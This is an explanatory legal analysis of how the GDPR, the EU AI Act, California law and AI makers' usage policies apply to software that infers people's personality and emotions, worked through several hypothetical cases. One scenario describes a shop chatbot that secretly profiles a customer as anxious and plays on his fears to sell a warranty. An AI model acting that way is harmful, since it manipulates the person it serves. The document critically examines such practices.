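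How a company words a label could therefore affect whether a user can correct it. Ruth can dispute "Ruth is introverted", but "People who write like this are introverted 65% of the time" may be true whether or not she is. Her best remedy might then be to have a note about the trade fair added, as long as the chatbot uses it.

*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that European law gives people too little protection against the conclusions companies draw about them. It contrasts *Nowak* with the 2014 judgment in *YS and Others*, where the same court held that the legal analysis in an application for residence was not itself personal data. The paper proposes that companies should have to justify a risky inference before using it, by explaining why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the purpose and whether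 the method is reliable. People could then challenge the inference.

This right is only a proposal, but it would set a demanding standard for personality software. A company that inferred personality from ordinary requests for help would have to defend a method whose results barely matched self-reports in Peters and colleagues' experiment. The GDPR's accuracy principle already requires companies to consider accuracy when they collect data, analyse them, build a profile and apply it.

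Ruth can also object to profiling without proving that the label is wrong. If the company relies on its legitimate interests to justify the profiling, it must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests. If the profiling is for direct marketing, the company must always stop.

### When a label reveals something more sensitive

The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, including health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. Personality traits are not on the list, but software can infer listed categories from unlisted data. The Working Party notes that a company might infer someone's health from their food shopping. It also cites a study in which Facebook likes, combined with limited survey information, correctly predicted whether male users were gay or straight 88% of the time.

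In case C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required officials to publish declarations of interests online. A declaration could name a spouse or partner, from which readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation. The court ruled that publishing such data counts as processing special-category data, even though nobody had stated the orientation directly.

In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 2023), the court held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is true. A chatbot company therefore could not avoid the rule by pointing out that its guesses about users' sexuality are often wrong.

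Neuroticism is the hardest personality trait to classify. A score that a company uses to find people likely to be depressed is very probably health data, but this is less certain if the company uses the score only to make a chatbot's tone more reassuring. The broader the court's reading, the more ordinary data it covers, since almost any detailed profile allows some guess about health or politics. If the data fall into a special category, the company also needs one of a short list of justifications, such as explicit consent.

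### Decisions made by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions: the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law authorises it. Companies must then provide safeguards, which may include a right to have a human intervene.

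An employer cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve" on every result. According to the Working Party, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

Most content fitted to personality and most targeted advertising would not reach the threshold. A subdued wedding speech is annoying, but far less serious than losing a job or being refused credit. But regularly showing high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty could be significant enough.

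The company that calculates a score can also fall under Article 22. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that sells personality scores to employers.

### What the AI Act prohibits

The AI Act's first bans have applied since February 2025, and four of them are relevant to inferring personality. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain the bans with many examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the bans mean.

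**Manipulation.** The first ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique also seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission mentions highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data as a possible example. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, because a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data.

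Ordinary personalised advertising remains legal. The European Commission contrasts manipulation with open persuasion, in which people know that someone is trying to influence them and receive accurate information. Personality-matched messages have shown only small effects so far, so a regulator might struggle to prove that matching an advert to someone's extraversion had seriously impaired their judgement.

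**Exploiting vulnerabilities.** The second ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. That list does not include being anxious, lonely or very trusting. A company that exploits such a trait could still break the ban on manipulation, but only if its conduct meets all of that ban's conditions.

The third ban, on **social scoring**, explicitly mentions "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics". A score can be a number, a ranking or a label. The ban applies if the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated social context, or to treatment unjustified by or out of proportion to the person's behaviour.

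Suppose an insurer buys the label "impulsive" from a chatbot company and charges the user more for life insurance. This resembles one of the European Commission's examples, in which an insurer sets premiums using unrelated spending data from a bank. A discount for users labelled "organised" could also count, because everyone else would pay more.

The ban also applies only to evaluations over "a certain period of time", so it may not cover a personality label from one short chat but could cover one built from months of stored memories.

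**Crime prediction.** The fourth ban covers systems that rely solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The police could not flag a man as a likely attacker just because software had rated him disagreeable. They may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. Here the Act uses "personality" much more loosely than psychologists do, with examples that include nationality, number of children and level of debt.

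### Why reading a face is different from reading a text

The AI Act also bans systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets this ban as covering only systems that use biometric data, because the Act defines emotion recognition as relying on such data. Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical features or physical behaviour, such as the face, voice, gestures or way of typing.

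The distinction produces some odd results. If a job applicant types, "I was terrified before my last presentation," software that infers fear from her words is not performing emotion recognition in the Act's sense, but software that infers it from the rhythm of her keystrokes is. The ban covers applicants as well as employees, so an employer may not infer emotions from keystroke rhythm in hiring.

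Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but subject to stricter rules. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the example of software that infers a player's emotions from a recording of their face during a computer game. It classes such systems as high-risk, and players must be told about them.

Software that infers extraversion from a photograph needs a different category from software that infers emotions, because extraversion is a lasting trait. The Act's recitals list personality traits among the characteristics that biometric categorisation systems can sort people by. Anyone who uses such a system must inform the people exposed to it. The Act bans biometric categorisation outright only for attributes such as race, political opinions and sexual orientation.

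Companies cannot avoid these rules by calling an emotion something else. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat an "angry attitude" the same as an angry emotion, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

### Which duties already apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These are the dates as of December 2026:

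| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans described above | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI, or that emotion recognition is in use | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for generators already on the market |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, including hiring and emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
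| High-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, divides the transparency duties between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* cover this duty in detail.

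None of these duties requires a chatbot to reveal that it is inferring personality from text. A company can satisfy the AI Act with a notice that reads "You are chatting with an AI assistant" while the assistant secretly rates the user's personality. The GDPR, however, requires companies to tell people about profiling whether or not the AI Act applies.

The postponement may also have a lasting effect, because high-risk systems already on the market before the new date have to meet the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore sell a hiring tool in 2027 and avoid the duties for years by making no significant changes to its design.

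### California and newer laws elsewhere

The California Consumer Privacy Act, which applies mainly to larger businesses, counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, predispositions, attitudes or abilities. A Big Five score fits this description more directly than it fits the GDPR's definition of profiling.

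In March 2022 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded in an opinion that people can ask to see the inferences a business holds about them, even if the business generated those inferences itself or based them on public information. The business does not have to reveal trade secrets, such as the method behind an inference. Consumers may also ask for corrections. The right to deletion is narrower, because the statute grants it for information collected *from* the consumer, which may not include an inference the business made itself.

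California's rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. These duties apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. Businesses must tell people before using it, explain the decision on request and in many cases let them opt out. Advertising does not count as a significant decision.

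Separate employment rules, in force since October 2025, apply California's discrimination law to automated hiring tools. The rules list tests that measure personality traits, attitude or "cultural fit" as examples. An employer is liable if such a tool unlawfully disadvantages a protected group, even if it measures personality accurately.

New York and California have also passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both mainly require operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Neither gives users a right to see a personality label.

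By contrast, a draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 proposed that providers of humanlike chatbots should be able to assess users' emotions and dependence, so that they could step in when someone was in distress. This duty would protect some users, but it would also require companies to make psychological inferences about all of them.

### What AI companies prohibit

Developers who build on a commercial language model must also follow its maker's usage policy. The table compares three published policies. Companies can change them at any time, so developers need to check the current version.

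| Policy | Evaluating people | Emotions and important decisions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Prohibits classifying people by social behaviour or personal traits, including profiling and inferring sensitive attributes | Prohibits inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Prohibits scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent | Prohibits emotion recognition, except for medical or safety reasons |
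| Google, December 2024 | Prohibits tracking people without consent and using personal data without legally required consent | Requires human supervision of harmful automated decisions in areas such as employment |

OpenAI's wording is the broadest. Read literally, it would prohibit a personality portrait even if the person described had agreed to it, though its mention of social scoring suggests that the company had more harmful uses in mind. The policy applies to OpenAI's customers, not the company, which gave ChatGPT users a "personality archetype" in its summary of 2025. Anthropic's and Google's rules depend more on consent, so an openly offered portrait would more easily comply with them.

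These policies offer little to the person being assessed. Ruth has no contract with the maker of the model behind her travel chatbot and may not know which model it uses. She could report a violation, but the maker would decide whether to act.

### A portrait with consent

Lena visits a museum in Vienna where an avatar asks five questions and paints her portrait. She agrees after a screen explains that software will estimate her personality from her answers, use this to choose the portrait's style and delete the estimate that evening.

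This is profiling, but the museum has a sound legal basis. Lena can withdraw her consent, and she has until the evening to ask which adjectives the software chose. The avatar's maker must make sure visitors know it is an AI, and the maker of the image generator must add a machine-readable mark to the portrait.

The rules become stricter if the avatar also reads Lena's face, as the Empathic AI Painter's avatar did. The museum must then tell her that emotion recognition is in use, and the high-risk duties will apply from December 2027. The museum could not use the same function to monitor its guards' emotions, because they are at work. A designer can avoid these stricter rules by leaving out the facial analysis, which the Empathic AI Painter did not need to choose a style.

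### A sales chat that adapts in secret

Tomás, who lives in Spain, asks an electronics shop's chatbot about a washing machine. The chatbot infers from his questions that he worries easily. It then keeps mentioning floods and broken motors until he buys a €60 warranty. The shop told him only that he was talking to an AI.

The shop has probably broken the GDPR, since it profiled Tomás without telling him and did not need the profile to sell him a washing machine. He could make it stop profiling him for direct marketing, but only if he found out about the profiling. The ban on manipulation is unlikely to apply, because losing €60 is hardly significant harm. It could well apply if the chatbot had used the same method to persuade him to put his savings into a risky investment.

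Consumer law may suit the €60 case better. The European Commission points out that the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices have no threshold of significant harm. A regulator would only have to show that the practice was likely to distort an average consumer's decision, not that it had changed Tomás's mind. If the chatbot exaggerated the risk of a flood, the exaggeration would be easier to establish than the effect of matching its tone to his personality.

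### A chatbot that interviews job applicants

Amara applies for a job in Dublin, and a chatbot interviews her in writing. It scores her low on conscientiousness and rejects her within a minute, without any person reading her answers.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies directly, since the law gives automated recruitment without human involvement as an example of a significant effect. The employer might rely on the exception for contracts, because the Working Party accepts that a firm with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. But the employer would still have to show that no less intrusive method would work, and let Amara contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. A personality score would be a weak basis for arguing that the software is necessary, given how differently hiring software has scored the same person's CV and online profile.

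If a recruiter makes the final choice, Article 22 might not apply, but the AI Act would probably still classify the tool as high-risk. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a human makes that decision. The Act exempts some tools that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but a commentator in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* says this exemption never covers a listed system that profiles people.

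Amara cannot rely on the high-risk duties until December 2027, and possibly not even then if the tool is already on the market. The employer would break a ban that already applies if it switched to video and used software to detect nervousness in her voice. The written interview remains legal under the AI Act, even though it labels her a careless person.
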